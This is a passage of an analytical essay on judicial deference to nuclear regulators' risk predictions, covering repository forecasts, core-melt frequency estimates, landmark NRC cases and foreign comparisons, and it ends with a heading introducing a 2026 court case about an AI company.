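On 7 July 2026, two weeks before the ruling, the NRC proposed to rewrite its NEPA regulations. The National Law Review's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Proposed Rule Streamlining Environmental Analysis* (2026) attributes the proposal to *Seven County*, new limits from Congress on the length of environmental studies, and a May 2025 order from President Trump to overhaul the agency's rules. Under the proposal, the NRC would consider mainly radiological effects. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) gives dust, noise and non-radiological air and water pollution as examples of effects the agency would leave out. This would partly return the agency to its position before *Calvert Cliffs*, when radiation was the only environmental harm it considered.

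Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul*, add that the agency would exempt more kinds of decision from review, let applicants prepare the environmental documents, and write deadlines and page limits into its rules. Severe accidents would stay within the scope of a review, since the harm they do is radiological. But the NRC would no longer have to publish a draft EIS, according to Nuclear News' *NEPA review changes coming under NRC proposed rule* (2026). In *Beyond Nuclear* the challengers' comments on a draft were what led the agency to explain its reliance on large margins, and Garcia used that explanation to uphold the rule. Without a draft, opponents of a single licence would have less chance to draw out such an explanation, and judges might have less to review. (A general rule would still need public comment under the APA.)

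The attorneys general of 14 states, together with Harris County, Texas, objected in comments to the NRC that, by the agency's own admission, the change would make its reviews less thorough. The comment period closed on 21 August 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that NRC officials had said in March that they were on course to meet the 23 November deadline for the rules required by the president's order. It is not clear whether they finished this one in time.

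## How the predictions that courts accepted turned out

In *Beyond Nuclear*, the D.C. Circuit accepted a forecast about licence terms that start in 2032 at the earliest, so nobody can check it yet. Many older forecasts can be checked, at least in part. It will take thousands of years to learn how waste behaves in sealed salt, but reactors have run long enough to give a rough idea of how often their cores melt. Regulators also had to predict politics, above all when the government would open a repository, and those predictions failed soonest and most plainly.

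### When a repository would open

Frank Pittman told the AEC's hearing in 1973 that salt beds would probably prove acceptable within ten to fifteen years. By then the AEC had chosen a salt bed at Lyons, Kansas, and had to give it up. In the 1960s government scientists had put spent fuel in an old mine there to test how salt withstood heat and radiation. The salt behaved much as predicted, and they found no serious problem. But old drill holes and a neighbouring mine made the site unusable, and the AEC had announced its choice before finding out what drilling and mining had done to the surrounding ground.

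Congress started again with the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. The Department of Energy signed contracts with plant owners to begin collecting their fuel by the end of January 1998. It examined nine sites and narrowed them to three before Congress, citing the cost, chose Yucca Mountain in 1987 (Rampal 2026). Nevadans came to call the 1987 law the "Screw Nevada Bill".

The department then repeatedly postponed the opening. In 1987 it changed the date to 2003, in 1989 to 2010, in 2006 to 2017 and in 2008 to 2020. In 2013, after giving up on Yucca Mountain, it proposed to have a repository somewhere by 2048. The planned opening was 16 years away in 1987 and 35 years away in 2013. The NRC's forecasts, first 2007–2009 and then 2025, were also wrong.

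The main obstacle to the Yucca Mountain repository was political. Congress has voted no new money for the project since the 2010 budget. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the NRC to continue reviewing the application with the money it had left. The agency's staff concluded that the repository would meet every applicable standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). They advised against allowing construction until the Energy Department had the necessary land and water rights and the environmental study was complete. Nevada never got its hearing on the staff's conclusion, so that prediction remains untested.

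Yucca Mountain is still the only candidate the law allows for a permanent nuclear waste repository, and the Department of Energy still budgets for guards there, but hardly anyone in power wants it. In July, *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026) reported that the Trump administration meant to look for willing states instead. The next day the department named Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah as finalists, out of 26 applicants, to host "innovation campuses" that might include storage or disposal. In August Nevada's senators proposed ruling out Yucca Mountain permanently (Portuondo, 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*).

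About 99,000 metric tons of spent fuel had accumulated by May 2026, nearly all of it at the plants that produced it, and the total grows by about 2,200 tons a year. *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026) lists 80 storage sites, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor to help pay for them. Because the Department of Energy broke its contracts with the plants' owners, the government has paid them $12.2 billion in damages.

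The zero-release assumption in *Baltimore Gas*, that no waste would escape from the repository, depended on someone building one. The NRC knew a good deal about salt but had no special knowledge of whether senators would agree on a site. The assumption has not been tested, because no such repository exists.

### The burst drum at Carlsbad

Since 1999 the Department of Energy has buried plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in a salt formation about 2,150 feet below the desert near Carlsbad, New Mexico. On 14 February 2014 radioactive material escaped from the plant into the open air.

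A technical team set up by the Department of Energy (2015) traced the release to a single drum, which burst because its contents reacted with one another. The drum held nitrate salts from Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to Physics Today's *Report faults management at Los Alamos and DOE for nuclear waste accident*, a manager there misread an instruction to soak up moisture with inorganic cat litter, and the staff used an organic absorbent made from wheat. Nitrates and organic matter can react and produce enough heat to burst a container.

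The release was small and contaminated 21 workers at low levels. EPA's *2014 Radiological Event at the WIPP* puts the highest public dose below 1 millirem, compared with a limit of 10 and a natural background of about 300 a year. Most of the material stayed underground, but the plant took no more waste for nearly three years.

This accident is weak evidence about the zero-release assumption, which applied only after a repository was filled and sealed. In 2014 the Carlsbad site was still open, and its ventilation system carried the particles up a shaft to the surface. A sealed repository has no ventilation, and the salt slowly closes around the waste. The assumption also concerned spent fuel and high-level waste, which give off far more heat than most weapons waste, so even a perfect record at Carlsbad would not show how hot waste behaves in salt.

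The cause of the accident is more worrying than its size. The NRC's task force had studied meteors, earthquake faults, groundwater and future drillers. The Carlsbad release came from a mistake about cat litter, which meant that a drum did not contain what the planners expected. A list of natural hazards would not have included that mistake. Calculations about a sealed repository also assume that it was packed correctly, which nobody can easily check after sealing, though one bad drum under half a mile of salt might well do no harm.

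### Fermi 1 and the fuel that melted

The Supreme Court dealt with an uncertain prediction about a reactor long before *Baltimore Gas*. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build Fermi 1 on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. It was a breeder reactor, designed to make more fuel than it used, and few people had experience with the type. The AEC's advisory committee was, in the Court's words, "at best noncommittal" about its safety. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway, and three labour unions objected.

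After long hearings, the AEC found reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run safely at the site. It also conceded that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material. The D.C. Circuit set aside the construction permit, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it, seven to two, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice Brennan reasoned that engineers might solve the open problems while they built the plant. The owners were building at their own risk, and the AEC could not treat their investment as a reason to grant an operating licence. Even with a licence, they would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each step.

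Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, did not believe that the AEC could ignore money already spent. Once an applicant had spent millions, he wrote, the "momentum" would be on its side, because "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" He called the majority's reading of the Act "a light-hearted approach" to the most dangerous process man had ever conceived.

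The AEC licensed the reactor in 1963. On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising the power, a loose piece of zirconium plate blocked the flow of liquid sodium coolant, and fuel in two of the reactor's 105 assemblies partly melted. The designers had added the plates late, as a safety measure, to spread out any fuel that melted. Nobody was hurt, and monitors recorded no contamination outside the containment building. The reactor did not run again until 1970, and it closed permanently in 1972.

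Each side could claim to have been right, because Fermi 1 did melt some of its fuel but the public came to no harm. People had already argued this way about an accident at SL-1, a small military reactor in Idaho, which killed its three operators in January 1961. Walter Reuther, the head of the auto workers' union, cited that accident in arguing against Fermi 1. According to Idaho National Laboratory, some replied that the accident showed he was wrong, since most of the radioactivity had stayed inside the building even though it had no engineered containment.

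But Douglas had predicted pressure on the regulator, and the meltdown does little to test that prediction. To know whether the investment affected the 1963 licence, we would have to know what the AEC would have done if nobody had yet spent any money.

### One core melt in 20,000 years

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full attempt to calculate how often a reactor core would melt. The team, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed the sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown, estimated how often each part would fail, multiplied the probabilities along each sequence and added up the results. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) gives the study's estimate as one core melt per reactor every 20,000 years of operation. With 100 reactors running, the country could expect one about every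 200 years.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate safety systems can produce a very low estimate of accident risk. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) cites a General Electric estimate from 1966, in which each of three major systems was expected to fail once in a hundred years, so all three would fail together once in a million years. This calculation is valid only if nothing can disable all three at once. The Fukushima plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of them in one day. If each generator had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 85 billion years.

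Rasmussen's team tried to allow for shared causes, but the review group that reported in 1978 thought the study's margins of error were much too small. The group also found that the study's summary, which compared the risk from reactors with the risk from meteors, described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary and said it did not "regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk. About ten weeks later, much of the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island melted. The study had been more accurate about the causes of accidents than about their frequency. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks and operators' mistakes were a greater danger than the large pipe breaks regulators worried about, and the accident began with a small leak that the operators misunderstood.

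Whether the world's experience contradicts the 1-in-20,000 figure depends on what one counts. The last column of this table shows how many times more likely each record would be if the true rate were 1 in 2,000 than if it were the study's 1 in 20,000. The calculation assumes that accidents are independent and that the rate never changes.

| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Years per melt | Support for 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 20,000 |
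|---|---|---|---|---|
| US power reactors to 2011 | 1 | 3,731 | 3,731 | 2 to 1 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 | 13 to 1 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted once | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 | 100,000 to 1 |

The American record alone is barely enough to distinguish the two rates, but Raju's larger count makes the study's figure look badly wrong. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives an even higher count, ten core melts in about 19,000 reactor-years.

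There is no official list of accidents. Governments report them to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it keeps the reports public for only twelve months, so researchers have to compile their own lists. Raju's list and the one by Rose and Sweeting have only three accidents in common: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Raju also includes two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France, one of which involved 50 kilograms of fuel, and another at Greifswald in East Germany. Rose and Sweeting leave those out but include a 1967 accident in Scotland. Both lists exclude Fermi 1, the reactor that the Supreme Court allowed near Detroit, because it was experimental.

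They also disagree about how to count Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting count one accident because one tsunami caused it, while Raju counts three because each reactor adds its own years of operation to the total. Three is the natural count for estimating how often a given reactor will melt. But the odds in the table were calculated as if every melt were independent, so the 100,000 to 1 figure is certainly too high.

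A fair test of the 1975 figure would use reactors like the ones it covered, which were American plants cooled by ordinary water. That excludes Chernobyl, a Soviet design that the NRC would not have licensed, and the French and Scottish reactors, which were cooled by gas. Fukushima is harder to exclude because its damaged reactors were General Electric designs from the same family as those at Peach Bottom, one of the two plants Rasmussen's team studied.

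Operators may also have learned from their mistakes. Rose and Sweeting found that the rate of accidents and incidents of all kinds fell from about 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. If core melts fell similarly, an average over the whole period overstates today's risk, but there have been too few core melts to tell. Raju allowed for large improvements over time and still rejected the claims that companies make for new designs, which run as low as one core melt in ten million years. Rejecting those claims is harder to justify from the record of old reactors, because it depends on how much safer the new ones are. But nobody should accept such a figure just because it came from a method similar to the one behind the earlier predictions.

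Some official estimates were higher. Rose and Sweeting note that later German and American studies put the rate between about 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 2,900, depending on the plant. The highest of these estimates is close to the observed worldwide rate.

### Allowing for the chance that the analysis is wrong

An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance has really calculated the chance on the assumption that the analysis is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the analysis is sound. Then

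P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The total risk is the sum of two terms. The first is the expert's estimate multiplied by the chance that the analysis is right. The second is the true risk if the analysis is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. Suppose the expert estimates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, in which case the true risk is one in ten thousand. The first term is then 0.99 in a million and the second is 1 in a million, so allowing for error roughly doubles the estimated risk, to about two in a million.

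The possibility of error matters much more when the estimate is smaller. In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the disaster would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

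One objection is that a mistaken analysis might just as well have overstated the danger. That is true of ordinary estimates, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other probability is higher. A second objection is that any argument could be wrong, so no risk could ever count as small. Ord and colleagues answer that two independent arguments are less likely to both be wrong than one alone, and that the remaining risk may be acceptable given the stakes.

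The weakest part of the formula is the chance of disaster if the analysis is wrong. Studies of retracted papers and hospital dosing errors suggest how often careful people make mistakes, and rates between one in a thousand and one in fifty seem reasonable. There is no similar evidence about how likely an unknown mistake is to lead to disaster, so an opponent of a reactor could choose a number that supports their case. The formula is therefore most useful as a check on very small figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts, using a physicist's remark that a particle collider had less than a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of creating a disastrous black hole. When the estimate is that small, the only useful question for a judge is how likely the physicist is to be wrong.

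The government's lawyer in *Baltimore Gas* told the justices that a new earthquake fault would cross a typical repository site once in 25 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the geological analysis is badly wrong, and a fault would then come once in a million years, the annual risk is about 26 times the stated figure. Yet the chance of a fault in 250,000 years is still only about 1 in 4,000, so the NRC could have accepted the correction and kept its conclusion. The NRC's wide margins in the 2024 accident study also give some protection against this kind of error, though the upper bounds and the later estimates both come from risk models.

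### Judging the courts by the results

A reasonable forecast can fail, so a failed forecast does not by itself prove that the judges were wrong to accept it. A critic would also have to show that somebody had better evidence at the time and that the court gave that evidence no weight because of its deference to the regulator.

The repository forecast comes closest to a case where deference did harm. Bazelon was right to worry that the NRC admitted a risk but never counted it against any reactor. But if Commissioner Gilinsky was also right that the waste table would hardly ever decide a licence, a ruling for the challengers would have made impact statements more candid without much changing which reactors were built. So far, the failed forecast has cost the government a great deal of money, but it has not caused a fire in a storage pool.

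The evidence on core melts is harder to use against the courts. A core melted at Three Mile Island four years after the D.C. Circuit let the AEC leave such accidents out of its impact statements. But nobody in that case had disputed the AEC's estimate of how likely they were, and a single American accident is only weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. The stronger criticism is that, by leaving meltdowns out, the AEC put off two questions that were worth asking even if its estimate was right: what a meltdown would do to the people nearby, and whether a cheap change to the plant would help.

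## What separates the cases regulators won from those they lost

Judges ruled on these forecasts before anyone could check them, so their accuracy cannot explain why regulators won some cases and lost others. The table compares fifteen rulings, and its fourth column shows whether the agency had examined the uncertain question and published its doubts before deciding.

| Case | What the regulator wanted to do | What the court mainly reviewed | Uncertainty studied and disclosed? | Result for the regulator |
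|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Power Reactor* (1961) | Let a novel reactor be built with safety questions open | Law | Yes | Won |
| *Calvert Cliffs* (1971) | Put off environmental review | Law | No | Lost |
| *Vermont Yankee* (1978) | Refuse cross-examination about waste | Procedure | Barely | Won |
| *Minnesota* (1979) | Pack fuel pools tighter without asking where the fuel would go | Missing finding | No | Lost |
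| *Baltimore Gas* (1983) | Tell licensing boards that buried waste would not escape | Prediction and policy | Yes | Won |
| *Metropolitan Edison* (1983) | Leave out illness caused by fear | Law | No | Won |
| *Three Mile Island Alert* (1985) | Restart Unit 1 without more hearings | Procedure | Mostly | Won |
| Diablo Canyon emergency plans (1986) | Leave out earthquakes | The NRC's reading of its own rule | No | Won, 5–4 |
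| *Limerick* (1989) | Skip the study of safer designs | Law and reasoning | No | Lost |
| Yucca Mountain (2004) | End the dose limit after 10,000 years | Law | Yes | Lost |
| Diablo Canyon casks (2006) | Leave out terrorist attacks | Reasoning | No | Lost |
| Oyster Creek (2009) | Leave out terrorist attacks | Law | Partly | Won |
| *New York* (2012) | Rely on a future repository and safe pools | Reasoning | Partly | Lost |
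| *New York* (2016) | Assume that people will always look after the casks | Prediction | Yes | Won |
| *Beyond Nuclear* (2026) | Call accident risk small at every plant | Prediction | Mostly | Won |

Regulators won nine of the fifteen cases. The cases were chosen for prominence and not at random, so the count is weak evidence of how regulators usually fare. No court in the six defeats overturned a finding that a reactor was safe enough to run. Regulators lost mainly under NEPA, where the remedy is more study.

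### Law, procedure or prediction

Whether a case concerned a prediction or a question of law only partly explains who won. The NRC won on its predictions in 1983, 2016 and 2026. On questions of law, the AEC lost in *Calvert Cliffs* and the EPA lost over Yucca Mountain, but the NRC won in *Metropolitan Edison* and at Oyster Creek.

The larger problem is that judges often choose the category and the result together, so the category does not explain the result. Judge Thomas saw the NRC's silence about terrorism as a gap in its analysis, but Judge Roth saw a legal question about causation. In 2012 the NRC presented its confidence in a repository as an expert prediction, and Judge Sentelle treated it as unfinished work.

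### Whether the agency had done the analysis

A better test is whether the agency had examined the particular thing it was unsure about, which fits eleven of the fifteen cases. The best evidence is the pair of *New York* rulings, because the agency, the fuel and the author of the opinion were the same both times, and the main change was a study of nearly 1,300 pages. The Ninth Circuit similarly ruled for the NRC in 2011, after the agency had assessed a possible attack on the Diablo Canyon casks.

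In three of the four exceptions (*Vermont Yankee*, *Metropolitan Edison* and Yucca Mountain), the court decided what a statute required, so the quality of the agency's analysis hardly mattered. The fourth, Diablo Canyon, is harder to explain. The NRC refused to hear any evidence about earthquakes and emergency plans and still won, though only by one vote and partly because the court deferred to the agency's reading of its own regulations.

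This rule calls for caution because it is easy to find one that fits fifteen known results, particularly with an exception for statutes. It is also loose enough that whether *Beyond Nuclear* fits depends on how the subject of the study is defined. The case fits only if the subject is accidents rather than ageing parts.

### Margins, courts and judges

A wide margin of error helped the NRC in *Beyond Nuclear*, and a table that overstated some harms helped it in *Baltimore Gas*. The NRC also won without such a margin in 2016, when it put no number on the chance that a repository would never open. In 2012 its finding that a pool fire was extremely unlikely looked like a margin, but the NRC lost because it had not examined the harm such a fire would cause.

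The identity of the court explains more. The Supreme Court sided with the nuclear regulator in all four cases in the table that it decided, and again in the Texas storage case of 2025. Yellin (1983), in *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government*, saw a practice of blocking judicial oversight of nuclear power. Case selection is another explanation for part of this record. The agency had lost in a court of appeals in all five cases, and the justices choose their cases, often to correct a ruling they doubt. They never heard *Calvert Cliffs* because the AEC did not appeal.

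Individual judges matter too, but not very predictably. Bazelon voted against the agency on waste in both 1976 and 1982. But Sentelle ruled both for and against the agency on spent fuel, and Judges Mikva and Wald, both appointed by President Carter, took opposite sides over Diablo Canyon. A judge's outlook probably decides close cases but matters much less when the agency has clearly failed to do the required work.

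### The case for super deference

Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, traces the name "super deference" to a 2003 article by Thomas McGarity and Wendy Wagner. He defends the practice in ordinary cases because agencies have expertise, can revise their judgments as evidence comes in, have to combine science with policy anyway, and were given the job by Congress. Adler sees no conflict with *State Farm*, because a court can examine an agency's explanation closely and still let the agency decide what incomplete data mean. He makes an exception where agency action intrudes on constitutional rights, as some limits on worship did during the Covid-19 pandemic, because Congress can decide how far courts should defer to an agency on scientific questions but not on constitutional ones.

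Somebody also has to decide before the evidence is in. *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law* (Davis, 1985) describes a 1974 case about asbestos. The workplace safety agency had cut the limit from five fibres per millilitre of air to two, but gave employers four years to comply, and unions objected to the delay. One medical expert expected no significant increase in disease from the delay, while another thought that nothing above two fibres could be justified. Judge McGowan could not say which was right, because nobody had the data. He called the choice "essentially legislative" and asked the agency to set out the policy considerations behind it. Insisting on proof would also have been a choice, because it would have favoured whichever rule was in force while everyone waited.

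Another argument for deference is democratic, that unelected judges should hesitate to overrule officials who answer to elected ones. In *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, Hammond (2024) accepts this and adds that a court that gets the science wrong damages its own standing. But she still prefers that courts take a hard look at agency decisions, which she thinks makes agencies use their experts better even in decisions that no court will review. In her 2011 article, *Super Deference, the Science Obsession, and Judicial Review as Translation of Agency Science*, she wanted judges to engage with an agency's science and restate it in terms that other people could follow.

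### The case against it

Some critics object to the doctrine's origins. Elliott (2021) argues that lawyers turned "a passing remark" in *Baltimore Gas* into a rule, and that judges are tempted by doctrines that excuse them from hard or unpleasant work. The Third Circuit's use of the remark in the Three Mile Island case lends the argument some support. Adler recounts that by the late 1980s one commentator was describing *Baltimore Gas* as "no look" review.

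Yellin made a more basic objection in 1983. Under super deference, a court is supposed to leave the science to the agency and decide the rest itself, but he thought the two could not be separated. To decide whether a low dose of benzene causes leukaemia, a regulator must first decide how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose it screens 1,000 chemicals, of which 100 are dangerous. Under a demanding standard of proof, it wrongly condemns 9 harmless chemicals and misses 40 dangerous ones. Under a looser standard, it condemns 90 harmless ones and misses only 10 dangerous ones. A statistician can work out those figures, but choosing between the standards depends on how one values workers' lives against the cost of needless rules. A court that defers to what the agency calls science therefore defers on that choice too.

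Yellin also compared the NRC with the workplace safety agency, which had openly discussed its doubts about benzene and whose limit the Supreme Court struck down in 1980. The NRC entered a zero for leaking waste and won in 1983. The comparison is a little unfair, because the NRC had published its doubts elsewhere and the benzene case turned largely on what the statute required. Yellin also conceded that the NRC's decision was "clearly supportable" on the Court's narrow view of it. Still, an official who read both rulings might well have concluded that it was risky to admit doubts.

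Wendy Wagner later called the resulting behaviour the "science charade". *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (Fisher, Pascual and Wagner, 2015) quotes her 1995 statement that agencies have many incentives to "cloak policy judgments in the garb of science". Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Professor Aaron Nielson on the Dangers of a Post-Chevron "Science Charade"* (2026) reports Nielson's argument that *Loper Bright* has made the temptation stronger. Agencies can no longer count on deference to their reading of a statute, but they can still hope for it on science. This harms the public even when the decision is sensible, because people who might have debated the values behind it end up disputing a scientific model instead.

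The last worry is that the agency may favour the industry it oversees, which ordinary review is poorly suited to catching. If the evidence supports any accident rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, a deferential court will uphold either figure. An agency that leans towards industry can therefore choose the lower rate and win every time, although the pattern would look suspicious to anyone who saw all the cases together. Deference removes one of the few chances for an outsider to correct a bias the agency already has.

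### Can judges learn what the experts know?

Fitzhenry and Canaparo (2025), in *Judicial Humility and Reticence in Administrative Law*, dispute the assumption that judges cannot understand agency experts. Both work at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Drawing on a paper by Paul Ray, they argue that expertise justifies deference only if the agency has expertise in the matter, a good decision needs it, the agency actually used it, and the court cannot reasonably acquire it. They say courts check the first three conditions but assume the fourth. Yet agency experts spend much of their time explaining their work to people without their training, including the political appointees who must approve a rule. Fitzhenry and Canaparo conclude that judges can also learn enough to review the rule.

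Fitzhenry and Canaparo are right that non-experts can learn technical material, and judges in several of the nuclear cases followed the technical arguments. But an appointee can call the engineers back with another question or have them run the model again, while a judge has only the briefs, the record and perhaps an hour of argument. Still, Fitzhenry and Canaparo mainly want judges to learn enough to notice when an agency has passed off a value judgment or a legal claim as a fact, not to replace purely factual findings.

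Experts don't know how a nuclear waste repository in salt will behave in 250,000 years, so teaching a judge everything they know about salt would not answer the question. This weakens the usual argument for super deference, because an agency's advantage over a court should be greatest where knowledge is well established and smaller where the experts are guessing. The better argument for deferring at the frontier of science is that Congress told the agency to make the guess. That argument supports deferring only to policy choices that the agency has made openly.

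### Do courts really defer more on science?

Most statistical studies address a different question, how courts treat agencies' readings of statutes. Barnett and Walker, in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, examined 1,558 such readings that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The courts upheld 71 per cent overall, and the rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when they applied the *Chevron* doctrine than when they did not. The doctrine itself may not explain that gap, because judges decided whether to apply it, and a judge who already agreed with the agency had reason to do so.

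In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models trained on experts' annotations to compare eras across about 500,000 published federal cases going back to 1875. Agencies did not consistently win more often after 1937 or after *Chevron* in 1984, though the law became more deferential both times. Stiglitz suggests that judges lack the time to redo most agency work whatever the test, and that in the few cases they care about, the test is flexible enough to allow the result they want. In *An Empirical Study of Judicial Review of Agency Interpretations of Agency Rules*, Pierce and Weiss (2014) report that nine of ten earlier studies also found that the choice of doctrine had little if any effect.

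A steady win rate does not quite prove that deference has no effect. Suppose that agencies win 70 of every 100 cases under a strict test. If judges start to defer more, agencies may take bolder positions and still win 70. Stiglitz discusses this problem and tries to limit it by calculating best-case and worst-case estimates, but he does not claim to remove it.

The studies of technical disputes describe how judges reason more than how often agencies win. The Environmental Law Institute's *EPA On Appeal* found that courts usually let the EPA choose between competing data and models. The agency was vulnerable when it had no factual support for a conclusion, used a model unsuited to the problem, left a step in its reasoning unexplained or failed to analyse a relevant factor. The nuclear cases closely match this pattern. Fisher and colleagues read every challenge to the science behind the EPA's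 national air-quality standards and found that the courts' scrutiny had become more rigorous over time. Yellin had noticed a similar trend in 80 major cases from 1960 to 1983.

None of these studies compares regulators' win rates on scientific questions with those on other questions. Judges say they defer more at the frontiers of science, but these figures do not show whether this deference changes who wins.

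### An agency that the president can direct

Several arguments for deference assume a particular kind of agency, and the NRC is changing. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months, set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions and weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The order also called for staff cuts as part of a reorganisation. On 13 June the president removed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, who said he was given no cause. The statute allows the president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

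That protection is probably gone. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, six Supreme Court justices held that Congress may not stop the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling directly covers only that commission, but leaves similar protections elsewhere on "precarious legal footing". On the same day, the Court preserved the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) interprets *Slaughter* as extending to the NRC, and Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell (2026) agrees that the NRC does the kind of work the majority assigned to the president. The justices did not decide whether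 the president may also directly remove lower officials whom an agency's leaders appoint.

The president's power to dismiss commissioners strengthens the democratic argument for deference but weakens the argument from expertise. Hammond's 2011 article presented the democratic argument as the claim that an agency is better placed than a court to decide if its science is mostly policy and an accountable executive controls it. The NRC fitted that description badly for most of its history because Congress had made it independent, as Pennsylvania's governor found in 1985. The dismissal power makes the agency more answerable to voters, but it also makes its decisions weaker evidence of what the engineers believe, since a commissioner who sides with worried staff may lose the job. A court that cites both democratic control and detached expertise should recognize this trade-off.

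The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025) proposes that courts check for agency expertise instead of presuming it. A judge would ask whether the decision calls for expert knowledge, whether the agency still employs people who have it, whether it consulted them, whether it gave a scientific reason for departing from their advice, and whether the record shows how it reached its conclusion. The paper's example is the EPA, which expected to lose almost 23 per cent of its January 2025 staff. At the NRC, a judge could compare the commissioners' decision with the staff's papers and the advisory committee's letters, though there is less to compare since the committee's role was narrowed in November.

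The questions would help reveal when an agency had overridden its engineers in writing, but they would be less useful if the pressure came by telephone. Political pressure is seldom recorded, and the Diablo Canyon judges declined even to read the transcripts of a closed meeting without stronger evidence of bad faith. The statute still sets some limits that an executive order cannot change. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency may not consider cost when it decides what "adequate protection" requires.

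Courts now have less reason to give the NRC the benefit of the doubt when its explanation is thin, but it is too early to conclude that its judgments no longer deserve respect. Many of its engineers remain, and presidents have always chosen its commissioners. *Beyond Nuclear* does not test whether that respect is still warranted, because the case concerned a rule adopted in August 2024.

### Germany and Japan

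German courts reached a similar division of labour from a stricter starting point. In the 1978 *Kalkar* decision, about a fast breeder reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament must make the basic choice for or against nuclear power, and that it had done so in the Atomic Energy Act. The Act requires precautions that match the current state of science and technology. If science shows that a precaution is necessary and engineers cannot yet provide it, the authorities must refuse the licence. Citizens must accept only the residual risk beyond the limits of "practical reason".

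In the 1985 *Wyhl* case, the Federal Administrative Court held that the executive assesses risk under that standard and that judges may not substitute their own assessment. Judges check whether the authority investigated sufficiently and made cautious assumptions, and the authority must consider respectable minority opinion as well as the prevailing view. This is close to the best explanation of the American cases, except that the German court stated it as a rule. It can also have more drastic effects. In 1988 the same court cancelled a construction permit for the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, whose owner had moved the buildings because of a geological fault without a proper new assessment. The plant, which was already running, shut down and never restarted.

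Japan's Supreme Court set its standard in 1992, when residents challenged the licence of the Ikata plant. Judges ask whether the safety criteria were unreasonable, or whether the expert review contained errors too serious to overlook. This test resembles the American one but differs in two ways. Japanese judges apply present scientific knowledge, whereas American judges generally confine themselves to the record the agency had. Also, although the residents bear the burden of proof in principle, the government must first show that its judgment was reasonable, because it holds the documents. In *Beyond Nuclear*, by contrast, Judge Garcia faulted the challengers for not producing an estimate.

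Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, residents had won only two rulings against Japanese reactors, and higher courts reversed both. Since then, results have varied from court to court. The suits are often against the power company, and in these judges have adapted the Ikata test. In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court barred Ikata's third reactor from running because of the danger from Mount Aso, a volcano about 130 kilometres away. The same court lifted the order in September 2018, imposed another in January 2020 and lifted that one on 18 March 2021. That same day, a district court in Mito barred the Tokai No. 2 reactor from running because the evacuation plans for the 940,000 people living within 30 kilometres were inadequate.

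## Anthropic v. Department of War (2026): two courts review a government judgment about AI risk

American, German and Japanese judges have all asked whether officials properly investigated a reactor's dangers before deciding what to do about them. In 2026 two American courts faced a similar question about Anthropic, an AI company. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had declared the company a risk to national security. A federal trial court in northern California ruled for Anthropic in August. The D.C. Circuit, reviewing a parallel declaration under another statute, ruled for the department in September.

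### The quarrel over military use

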